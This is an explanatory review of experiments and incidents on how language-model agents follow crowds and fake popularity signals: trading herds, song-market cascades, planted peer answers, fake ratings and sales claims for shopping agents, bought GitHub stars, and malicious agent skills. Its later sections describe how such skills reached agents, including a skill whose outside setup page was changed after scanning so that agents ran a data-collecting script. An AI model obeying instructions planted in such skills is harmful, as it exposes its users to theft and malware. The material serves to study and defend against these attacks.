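In all of their cascade trades, the models traded against the crowd rather than herding, and their written explanations suggest why. In about 63% of the explanations, the model worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, getting 70 for white and 30 for blue. For example, when sales had driven the price down to 15.52, one agent bought despite a blue signal because it valued the asset at 30. But the price already reflected the blue signals behind those sales, and one more lowers the expected value to about 7.3, so the agent paid more than twice the asset's expected value. A model's explanation is not always a reliable account of how it decided, but this one fits the trades. In one round, all the Claude 3.5 agents declined to trade on a blue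 signal when the price was exactly 30, as they would if they valued the asset at 30.

The same habit cost the models money. Herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions in the slow market and 38% in the fixed-price market, but the models never herded in those cases.

Hansen and Lee then imitated a firm that tunes its agents for profit. The original instructions already explained how profits worked, so the researchers calculated the best choice themselves and told the model whenever it was optimal to follow the herd. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the slow market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still passed up many opportunities, and Nova Pro never herded in that market. The result shows that most of these models will herd when instructed to, but not that a profit motive leads them to work out what other people's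 trades reveal.

How often the models followed their own signals also depended on the signals' colors. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, and Llama 3 sometimes bought on either color. Claude 3.7, which they ran with extended reasoning, behaved much as before. The experiment was small, with at most 256 decisions per model in each version, and all four models are now old.

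### A song market with runaway favorites

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues gave agents no price, stated odds or right answer. It adapts Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. In the original, human participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them among separate "worlds" that all offered the same songs. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in worlds where people could see how often others had downloaded each song.

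Two later experiments on people used planted signals. Salganik and Watts (2008) showed participants false popularity counts for songs, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered in popularity. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that a single arbitrary upvote could start herding in later ratings.

Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favorite kinds of music. In one world per model, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts, so their recommendations measure how much each song appeals to that model on its own. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed counts, which started at zero, beside the song titles. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

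To measure how far the counts shifted choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, q is its share in the world without them, and the sum is over all songs. D is zero when the shares are identical. If two songs have equal appeal but one ends up with 90% of the recommendations, D is 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2), or about 0.37. The models' average D was 1.19 in worlds with sorted lists, roughly four times the figure for people in Music Lab. With songs in random order, their average was about nine times the human figure.

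Different songs also became popular in different worlds. With sorted lists, a song's share of the recommendations differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average share of 2.1% for the 48 songs. Without counts, two random groups of the same size differed by 0.3 points. The worlds in each condition had the same model, songs and instructions, so chance differences between early choices must have grown into these gaps.

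The choices of the first 30 agents therefore mattered a lot. The next table shows how closely songs' popularity among those agents correlated with their popularity among all later agents, and how closely songs' popularity correlated with their appeal in the world without counts.

| Population | Random order: first 30 | Random order: own appeal | Sorted list: first 30 | Sorted list: own appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
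| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Agents that run on the same model tend to choose the same songs even without copying, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents' choices does not prove that later agents copied them. But if shared preferences were the whole explanation, the choices of 1,440 independent agents should predict popularity at least as well as those of the 30 early agents. With sorted lists, the independent agents' choices predicted popularity less well for all 13 models. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, for which popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.12 with the songs' own appeal.

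Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the crowd less. With sorted lists, the other models diverged 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did, and GPT-5's divergence was close to that of humans. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less. Because the reasoning models mostly had the higher scores and there were only 13 models, it is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability matters.

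Although the models resisted herding more, their cascades did not consistently correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 worlds with human participants, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' own appeal better than the first half did. The models' downloads did not move consistently toward or away from that appeal, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that longer runs might produce a correction.

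The comparison with people is rough because people listened to real songs and decided how many to try, while the models read the lyrics of exactly four. The limit of four also helps explain the effect of popularity. Agents had to choose songs by title before they could read the lyrics, so songs with low counts often went unread. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs, the average divergence with sorted lists fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

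### Planted answers and false ratings

In the trading and song experiments, the agents themselves produced every trade and recommendation that later agents saw. Other researchers have made up the crowd's choices, which is closer to what a manipulator does.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they showed the model the answers of six invented peers, without reasons, and asked again. In one condition all six peers were right, in another all six were wrong, and in a third, three were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

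| Model | Right to wrong: peers split | Right to wrong: all peers wrong | Wrong to right: peers split | Wrong to right: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with split peers, unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the split peers already favored the right answer. Qwen, for instance, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, yet by this measure it looks twice as easy to mislead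 as to correct. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder.

Unanimous peers overturned correct answers anywhere from under a fifth of the time to nearly always. Some of these changes had little to do with the peers' answers, since Mistral and Llama still changed 44% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Larger models may resist peer pressure better. Hashemi and colleagues report that Weng and colleagues (2025) found some conformity in all eleven models they studied, but more independence in the larger ones.

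In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models copy a financial expert. They collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each of which opens by rating a company as bullish, neutral or bearish. They showed 18 models the original report, the report without its rating, or the report with a false rating that contradicted the analysis, then asked the models for their own ratings.

Without the rating, GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time, presumably because the analysis pointed the same way. Adding the rating in the analyst's opening sentence raised agreement to 94.6%, which removed more than half of the remaining disagreement. Hu and Zhao report that adding a rating, whether genuine or false, increased agreement by 5 to 10 points, depending on the model. If that holds for the false ratings, they changed only a small share of decisions, and it would be an exaggeration to say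 that models in general copy whatever rating they see.

Copying the analysts did not improve the models' predictions. When shown the analysts' rating, the models correctly predicted the stock's performance about 33% of the time, no better than the analysts. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Moving prices cannot explain why the models didn't herd in the trading experiment. When Hansen and Lee fixed the price, the models followed their own signals even more closely, although herding was now often the best choice.

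Differences between generations of models don't explain the different results either. The two experiments had no models in common, and the song experiment included newer ones. But its more capable models herded less, so using newer models should have made the results more alike.

The song cascades grew so large because of feedback, since small differences in the counts could build up over 720 agents. But feedback only amplifies an existing tendency to copy. The traders also saw a growing record of earlier choices, yet they didn't herd in the slow market, even when Hansen and Lee extended it from 8 rounds to 20. The models that copied fictitious peers or analysts did so without any feedback.

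A better explanation is that models use the evidence whose meaning is clear from the prompt. In the trading experiment, the prompt gave the private signal's accuracy as 70%, from which a model could calculate a value in one step. The earlier trades had no such number, so a model had to work out what they revealed. The song experiment reversed this, because an agent choosing what to read had only its persona's tastes, a list of titles and a precise count beside each one.

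*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) offers a partial test, because its prompts stated the accuracy of both the model's own evidence and other people's opinions. In one task, a model received one symptom and the opinions of one to three other clinicians, and had to choose between two diagnoses. The prompt described the symptom and each opinion as 66.7% accurate. The stated accuracy was 55% in a legal task and 70% in an investment task. The nine models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also used in the trading experiment.

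These models did use other people's decisions. They chose the option the evidence favored in 85% to 94% of cases when it led by a single source, and in at least 98.6% when it led by two or more. Three advisers who all contradict a model's private signal give their option a lead of two or more, so the models apparently gave up their private signals when they should have.

In the legal task, however, the models overrated the advisers. Perfect use of Bayes' rule would give every source a weight of 1, but the models gave advisers more than 1.55 and their own evidence 0.81. If one adviser disagrees with the model's evidence, the two should cancel out, but with these weights the model follows the adviser. Advisers who might be fake should get less weight, not more. The experiment can't show that low accuracy was the cause, because only the legal task used an accuracy of 55%.

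The explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests the same models on both kinds of task. Researchers could tell the models how reliable the song recommendations are, or withhold the accuracy of the trading signal. Ren and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested which behavior prevails in live markets, where agents receive both clear signals and ambiguous evidence from other traders.

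### How many opinions a crowd contains

*Position* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that capable models herd less. It describes agents that judge applications one after another. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. *Position* attributes this to cascades that grow stronger as models get larger.

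But agents can agree without following one another. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and those on the less popular side earned a reward. All the agents chose at once, so none could copy another's current choice. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than ten running a weaker model, but the advantage was small and noisy. When six of the 11 ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did worse than the rest because they tended to choose the same side. The same pattern appeared in a control where agents shared a rule that didn't depend on what the crowd did. The large models in *Position* may likewise agree, and repeat one another's errors, partly because they would have made the same decisions alone.

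Why agents agree hardly matters to an agent that follows them. Ten purchases by copies of one model are not ten independent judgments, even if every purchase is genuine.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, measure how many independent opinions a group really combines. Suppose that each agent starts with its own estimate of some quantity, the estimates are equally reliable, and the agents then discuss it. The group's final average is a weighted average of the starting estimates, with weights w that add up to 1. The effective sample size is

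N = 1 / Σ w²

If 100 agents have equal weights, N is 100. If one agent has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest, N is only about 4, so the group is no more accurate than four people who think independently.

In Liu and colleagues' model, an attention setting determines how strongly each agent concentrates on its most influential sources. They prove that if nearly every agent is influenced mainly by the same source, and attention is narrow enough, N can't exceed 8 no matter how many agents join. Wider attention raises N, but N reaches the full number of agents only if all agents have the same number of connections.

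One experiment tested this with 24 agents that each held a different clue to a problem. The researchers made the most influential agent confidently wrong and controlled attention by choosing whose messages each agent received. When attention was narrow, the group usually adopted the influential agent's answer. Widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points, and removing the source of the wrong answer also stopped the group from converging on it. Because the researchers controlled attention, the experiment shows how a system's design can make agents follow the crowd, but it doesn't show how narrowly language models focus when they choose whose messages to read. Nearly all the agents also ran on one small model.

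### An attacker who moves first

An attacker who controls only the first few choices would have the best chance in a setting like the song market. The first 30 honest agents can make at most 120 recommendations, an average of 2.5 per song. If ten fake accounts arrived before them and all recommended the same song, it would start ten recommendations ahead and, if the list is sorted, at the top. Much smaller accidental leads seem to have been enough to make the worlds diverge. The attack would need far more fake accounts after hundreds of agents had added their recommendations.

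Hashemi and colleagues did not test such an attack. The closest evidence they cite is from Wu and colleagues (2025), who planted popularity counts on a question-answering platform and found that models shifted toward the options that seemed popular. The models also tended to choose more of what they already preferred, so a planted lead may work best for those options. In the song market, a high count could also influence an agent's verdict after it had read the lyrics, but the agent could still reject the song, and then the count would not grow. Product ratings and download counts create similar conditions, with a number beside each option and no indication of how reliable it is.

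An early lead helps an attacker less when the model can still see honest answers. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, but only 4.1% when three of the six peers were right and the rest disagreed among themselves. An attacker would therefore want to control every answer that a model sees, or to occupy a position like that of the influential agent in Liu and colleagues' network, because a few widely read accounts could do more damage than many that are rarely read.

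Staged early trades would have worked badly against the models in Hansen and Lee's first market. Two staged purchases raise the price from 50 to 84.5. An agent that values the asset at 70 with good news and 30 with bad news then sells either way, which pushes the price back down and leaves the manipulator with a loss. Tuning the agent for profit can remove this protection. Hansen and Lee's advice to follow the herd assumes that every trade reflects a genuine signal. In their fixed-price market, two staged purchases at the start would trigger the advice to buy, even for an agent whose own signal is bad.

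## Fake ratings, downloads and stars aimed at shopping and coding agents

Like the agents in the song market, shopping and coding agents see numbers beside their options. Shops display ratings and sales figures, and software sites display download counts and stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like or want to find again. Sellers can buy or invent all of these numbers, and how much they gain depends on how much the numbers influence an agent's choice.

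### Ratings and labels in a mock shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested shopping agents with ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent reads them. Each agent visited a mock online shop with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to its cart. The products were in the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale. In two-thirds of the planned trials, the program also inserted a line under one product's title. The ten possible lines included "This product is a best seller!", a claim that over 50,000 customers had bought the product, and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter.

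The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to the chance that some of the models would choose a product.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Inserted line | Inserted line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
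| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | Not tested |

Ratings had the largest effect on most models. For 15 of the 17, a higher rating raised the chance of selection by 21 to 81 percentage points. The other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, chose mainly by the order of the products. Cherep and colleagues conclude from a further test that a modest advantage is enough to sway a model and a larger one adds little. If so, a seller needs only enough fake reviews to move slightly ahead of the nearest competitor.

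The inserted lines worked mostly as tie-breakers. They shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points when the products could differ in rating and price, and by 53 points when rating and price were equal. The Wirecutter recommendation was the most effective line, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and then the best-seller label.

A strong response to a tie-breaker can be reasonable. If two products are otherwise equal and good products are even slightly more likely to be best sellers, the sensible choice is always the best seller. Relying on ratings is harder to defend, because earlier research cited by Cherep and colleagues found that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality.

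They also conclude that the agents were often three to ten or more times as sensitive to these cues as people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it compares repeated responses from a single model with those of 30 people with different tastes. Each person might follow one kind of cue quite consistently, but their choices would partly cancel out in the average. Still, the model's consistency makes agents an attractive target for manipulators, since all shopping agents that use the same model are likely to respond in the same way.

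The user's stated preferences can override the cues. In six of the models, a note that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of such a recommendation. When the note said the user valued them highly, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time. The agents treated these preferences as all-or-nothing, and let one preference outweigh other considerations such as price.

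### Claims that help and claims that backfire

Sellers usually can't edit their ratings, but they can write whatever they like in a product description. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested how claims in these descriptions affect a model's recommendations. They gave a model a list of ten fictitious coffee machines, cameras or books and asked it for suggestions. They then changed one product's description, repeated the request 100 times and counted how often the model recommended that product. The models were three sizes of Llama, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Mistral Large 2.

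Adding a sentence written by marketing experts, such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!", to a coffee machine's description raised its recommendation rate by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead rewrote the whole description to include the same idea more subtly, the rate rose by 10 to 20 points for five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral, did not recommend the machines significantly more often, but it ranked some of them higher.

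Two familiar sales techniques backfired. Describing a coffee machine as exclusive lowered its recommendation rate by 24 to 30 points, and saying that stock was running out lowered it by 14 to 22 points for five of the six models. Expert endorsements had no consistent effect. Claiming a discount worked well even though the price stayed the same. By the researchers' averages, it raised recommendations of coffee machines at least as much as halving the price did.

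These averages include only the products whose rates changed significantly, so they overstate the effect on a typical product. For example, the largest Llama model's 20-point gain from the subtler popularity claims is an average over three of the ten coffee machines. The effects were smaller with real Amazon products, whose descriptions are longer and already contain a lot of sales talk. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popularity claim helped three of ten laptops, raising their recommendation rates from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13% and 12% to 32%.

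### What a claim is worth in money

If a weak claim already makes a model pick a product every time, a stronger claim can't raise the choice rate, so the rate can't show the difference between the two claims. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by measuring how much extra a model will pay for a product with a given claim. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add a one-sentence claim to one description, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the claim's price-equivalent.

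They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using 12 product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. The two products in each pair came first equally often and carried the claim equally often, so neither the order nor the choice of product could distort the averages. They separately tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. The table gives the premium for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

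| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
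| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with this claim every time, but it also chose a product with a neutral factual sentence almost every time. Some of the claim's effect on choice rates may therefore come from adding any sentence, whatever it says.

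This helps explain the mixed results for scarcity. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the headphones that were almost out of stock 95% of the time, so the scarcity claim would look powerful in a test that measured only choice rates. But the claim was worth only 1.6% of the price, no more than the neutral sentence. Claude Sonnet chose the same headphones only 19% of the time, consistent with the negative effect Filandrianos and colleagues found.

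Claims of modest popularity were worth almost nothing to any model in the table, and the premium jumped somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 customers. The larger number may not be the only reason for the jump, because the stronger claims also call the product a best seller. The relevance of an endorsement mattered too. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, while one from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%.

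The premium depends on how sensitive a model is to price as well as on how persuasive it finds the claim. In a simple version of Buecheler and colleagues' model, a claim adds an amount a to a product's appeal, and each percentage point of extra price subtracts an amount s. The two products are equally appealing when a = s × g, so the premium is

g = a / s

A model that is half as sensitive to price will therefore pay twice the premium for an equally persuasive claim. Claude Sonnet favored products with the experts' endorsement when prices were equal, but it almost never accepted a 10% higher price for an identical product, so the endorsement was worth a premium of only 1.6%. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time. It preferred headphones with the strong popularity claims even when they cost more than twice as much, but this reflects its indifference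 to price more than the strength of the claims.

The percentages are rough. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the task changed the value of strong claims by up to 8 percentage points. Most of the detailed results also come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Writing a false sales claim costs nothing, so under the profit condition given earlier, only the expected penalty can make it unprofitable, as with a fake order that never trades. A careful follower would give less weight to a sales figure in the seller's own description than to a count kept by the shop. None of these three studies compares the two, so they don't show whether models make that distinction.

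### The market in fake stars

GitHub counts a project's stars itself, so a manipulator who wants a higher count has to produce actual stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within the same month, as they would if a vendor were using them to fill orders.

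The search found 6 million suspected fake stars out of 326 million. Because fake accounts had starred some projects only as camouflage, He and colleagues then kept only projects with a sudden surge of more than 50 fake stars. This left 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign. Campaigns became much more common in 2024. In July, they involved about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month.

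The detection method appears to work, although nobody can verify each star. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. It also flagged 81% of the projects in a known malware network. It would miss small campaigns because it excludes projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars.

Most of the deleted projects had names that advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Hao He and colleagues infer that these were probably disguised malware. Among the surviving projects they examined by hand, 23% were spam or phishing and 17% were AI projects, the next largest group. Startups have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat them as a sign of success.

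Few of these projects reached the places where developers normally find software. Only 78 appeared on GitHub's trending page, in the five programming languages with available records. Another 229 were linked to packages in software registries, where developers and coding agents get code to install, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

Fake stars were also only weakly associated with later real stars. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was followed by a 0.07% increase in its real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% after the same increase in real stars. After two months the relationship turned slightly negative. This analysis can't show that the fake stars caused either change. A project that buys stars may also be advertising in other ways, and an incompetent owner may be more likely both to buy stars and to lose users.

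### A skill with 4,000 fake downloads

Three incidents in 2026 involved fake add-ons for AI agents. The first began as an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln. He published a skill, a package of instructions that teaches an agent a task, for an AI assistant then called Clawdbot. He advertised it as a way to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. O'Reilly told The Stack that he had used a simple script to inflate its download count to more than 4,000, which was possible because the registry didn't check for repeated downloads by the same person.

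The skill rose to the top of the registry's download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, those who used it saw a harmless message telling them they had been hacked.

O'Reilly showed that the count was easy to fake and that real people then installed the skill. He did not show how many installed it because of the count, because he had no identical skill with an honest count to compare it with. The joke in its name may have attracted some of them. His explanation is about people, who see a high count and assume that a popular skill is safe. The reports don't describe an agent choosing the skill on its own.

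Researchers later found another flaw in the same registry, now called ClawHub. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the flaw let an attacker move any skill to first place, and warns that both users and agents could then download it. The risk to agents is plausible, but the first incident did not demonstrate it.

### A skill with borrowed stars

In the second incident, the security firm AIR obtained a high star count without faking any stars. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR submitted a skill for building web pages to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The skill was accepted after a few days. People had given the stars to the collection, most or all of them before it included AIR's skill, so anyone who read them as approval of the skill itself was mistaken.

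AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill told agents to follow setup instructions on an outside web page. After security scanners had approved the skill, AIR changed the page, and the new instructions made agents run a harmless script that collected the user's email address.

The security firm Trail of Bits had already got past several of the scanners, so their weakness is well established. Only AIR claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, and it was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the effect of the stars. People installed the skill after seeing an advertisement, and some may never have looked at the star count. Their agents followed the skill's instructions only after the owners had chosen it.

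### FakeGit and a project with five stars

The third case, FakeGit, was a real criminal campaign. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which sells a secure browser for businesses, counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects. More than 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services and data. The projects copied legitimate software and real developers' profiles, and their instructions led to a program that stole passwords. Public directories of agent tools listed them more than 600 times.

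Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the projects. One person or script can download a file many times, as O'Reilly's experiment showed, so this is not a count of victims. The campaign had targeted human developers for years, so most of these projects may have had nothing to do with agents.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from tests by Island's researchers. When they asked Gemini for a free MCP server for Walmart, it recommended a malicious project first. ChatGPT listed three options and called the same project the best place to start. In another test, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, Claude detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the malicious skill.

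The agents found these projects without a link from the user, but the tests give little reason to think that popularity misled them. The fake Walmart server had only five stars, but its name matched the request almost exactly and its description promised what the user wanted. The agents passed the recommendation or instructions to a person, who would still have had to install the program. Other projects in the campaign had 63 or 90 stars, enough to look established at a glance, but Island doesn't report testing whether the stars made agents more likely to recommend them.

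### Two field experiments that found no effect

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*) reports two experiments from 2023 that tested whether fake popularity brings in users. Each gave fake popularity to randomly chosen projects and compared them with the rest.

For the first experiment, the researchers randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages with public GitHub pages. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25. Fifty stars can cost as little as $5, or ten cents each. The typical package starred only by acquaintances ended up with 20 more stars than the typical untreated package, and the typical package that also got bought stars ended up with 69 more. Over the next five months, neither group had significantly more downloads than the untreated packages. The added stars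 didn't attract more real stars or contributors either.

In the second, much larger experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,823 packages 100 times, while another 19,142 packages were left alone. After the script stopped, the gap between the typical package in each group stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months. It would have kept growing if the higher counts had attracted users. The results rule out a lasting gain of more than about 0.1 downloads a day for the typical package.

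The study's estimate for the average package is much less precise, because a few very popular packages dominate the average. Shen and colleagues can't rule out an average gain of up to 4,211 downloads a day. The typical package is also a poor guide to the danger from malware, since an attacker may need only one careless company among thousands of potential victims.

These results are consistent with O'Reilly's experiment. He added 4,000 downloads, 40 times as many as the script did, which moved his skill to the top of a chart where people were looking for something to install. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept their changes too small to put the packages on GitHub's trending page. Their experiments therefore test whether a somewhat higher number persuades people who have already found a package, and they didn't measure how many people saw the number. A fake count may help a product more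 by making it easier to find than by making it look good.

They suggest that developers disregard such numbers because a bad package can break their software, so they have a reason to read the documentation and check whether anyone maintains the code. This explanation is consistent with the upvote experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, who found no herding on posts about information technology.

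### Whether coding agents would ignore the numbers too

The field experiments measured downloads in 2023, when people still chose most packages themselves. Shen and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a coding agent selects and installs packages with little human oversight, because the scrutiny that protected developers may be missing. The mock shop experiments support this concern. People responded only weakly to ratings and labels that decided many of the agents' choices, so a test on people could easily miss an effect on agents. Because copies of one model tend to choose alike, a small change in a count could also affect many installations at once.

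There are also reasons to expect fake counts to have little effect on coding agents. The field experiments added few stars and downloads, and the models that Buecheler and colleagues tested paid almost nothing extra for a product with 1,000 customers. If models judge software similarly, 69 stars would influence them no more than they influenced people. An agent can also read a package's source code much faster than a developer can, as Claude did in the runs where it rejected the malicious skill. And an agent that relies on what it learned in training will tend to suggest established packages, so it may never suggest a new one with a few bought stars.

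The task probably determines which of these effects is stronger. An agent that needs a common tool can use packages it already knows, but one looking for an unusual connector has to search, and may find several unfamiliar projects that all claim to do the job. The shopping agents relied most on labels in a similar situation, when nothing else distinguished the products.

Shen and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving coding agents a choice of packages and varying the stars and downloads. Such a test would harm nobody and could use much larger fake counts than an experiment on a live site. Researchers could also adapt the idea of a price-equivalent to free packages by gradually worsening the more popular package's maintenance record, instead of raising its price, until the agent chose it only half the time. That would show how much worse a maintenance record the agent will accept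 for an extra 10,000 stars.

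## Inflated citations and agents that read research

Research agents also have to choose among papers they know little about. A scholarly database may return hundreds on a question, each with a count of the later papers that cite it. A citation looks like the choice of an informed actor, because a researcher who cites a paper presumably knows the field. But even an honest citation is weak evidence, because researchers also cite papers to criticize them or because everyone else cites them. Citing what everyone else cites lets a count grow much as the song counts did. A citation becomes a staged signal when someone plants it to make a paper or an author look more important.

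### How a citation reaches an agent

Some research agents use citation counts directly to rank papers. In the system described in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a model writes six to ten search queries, and an ordinary script sends them to Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. For each query, the script finds up to 25 papers, ranks them by citation count and keeps those with usable bibliographic entries until it has 8 to 15 references. The model that writes the paper can cite only what the script has retrieved. The survey-writing system in *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) gives citations half the weight in its ranking and divides the rest between the authors' impact and the venue's reputation. Both systems apply a fixed rule, so an inflated count can affect the selection before any language model can check it.

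Other agents see the citation count in search results and decide how much weight to give it. Citations also influence models through training, because heavily cited papers come up more often in the training text. Citations bought after a model is trained can still change what it finds when it searches, though not what it learned in training.

### Do models prefer highly cited papers?

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked models to suggest replacements from memory. About 65% of GPT-4's suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. Well-known papers are easier to recall, so part of this gap could come from GPT-4 inventing references when the right paper was obscure.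 But the gap was still 1,257 when the researchers compared each real suggestion only with the reference it replaced. It also remained after they allowed for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

Newer models show the same preference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' citations with the human citations in 1,746 papers on language processing. The models cited more popular and older work, and cited less critically. Their preference for popular work was strongest in passages contrasting a paper's own work with someone else's, where people more often cite recent, little-known papers.

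None of this proves that models respond to the citation counts themselves. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the citation counts and venues of 120 real papers, replaced the authors' names and shuffled the dates. Eleven models then wrote short articles, each citing at most 10 of 30 randomly chosen papers. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such concentration, although one of them did most of the work.

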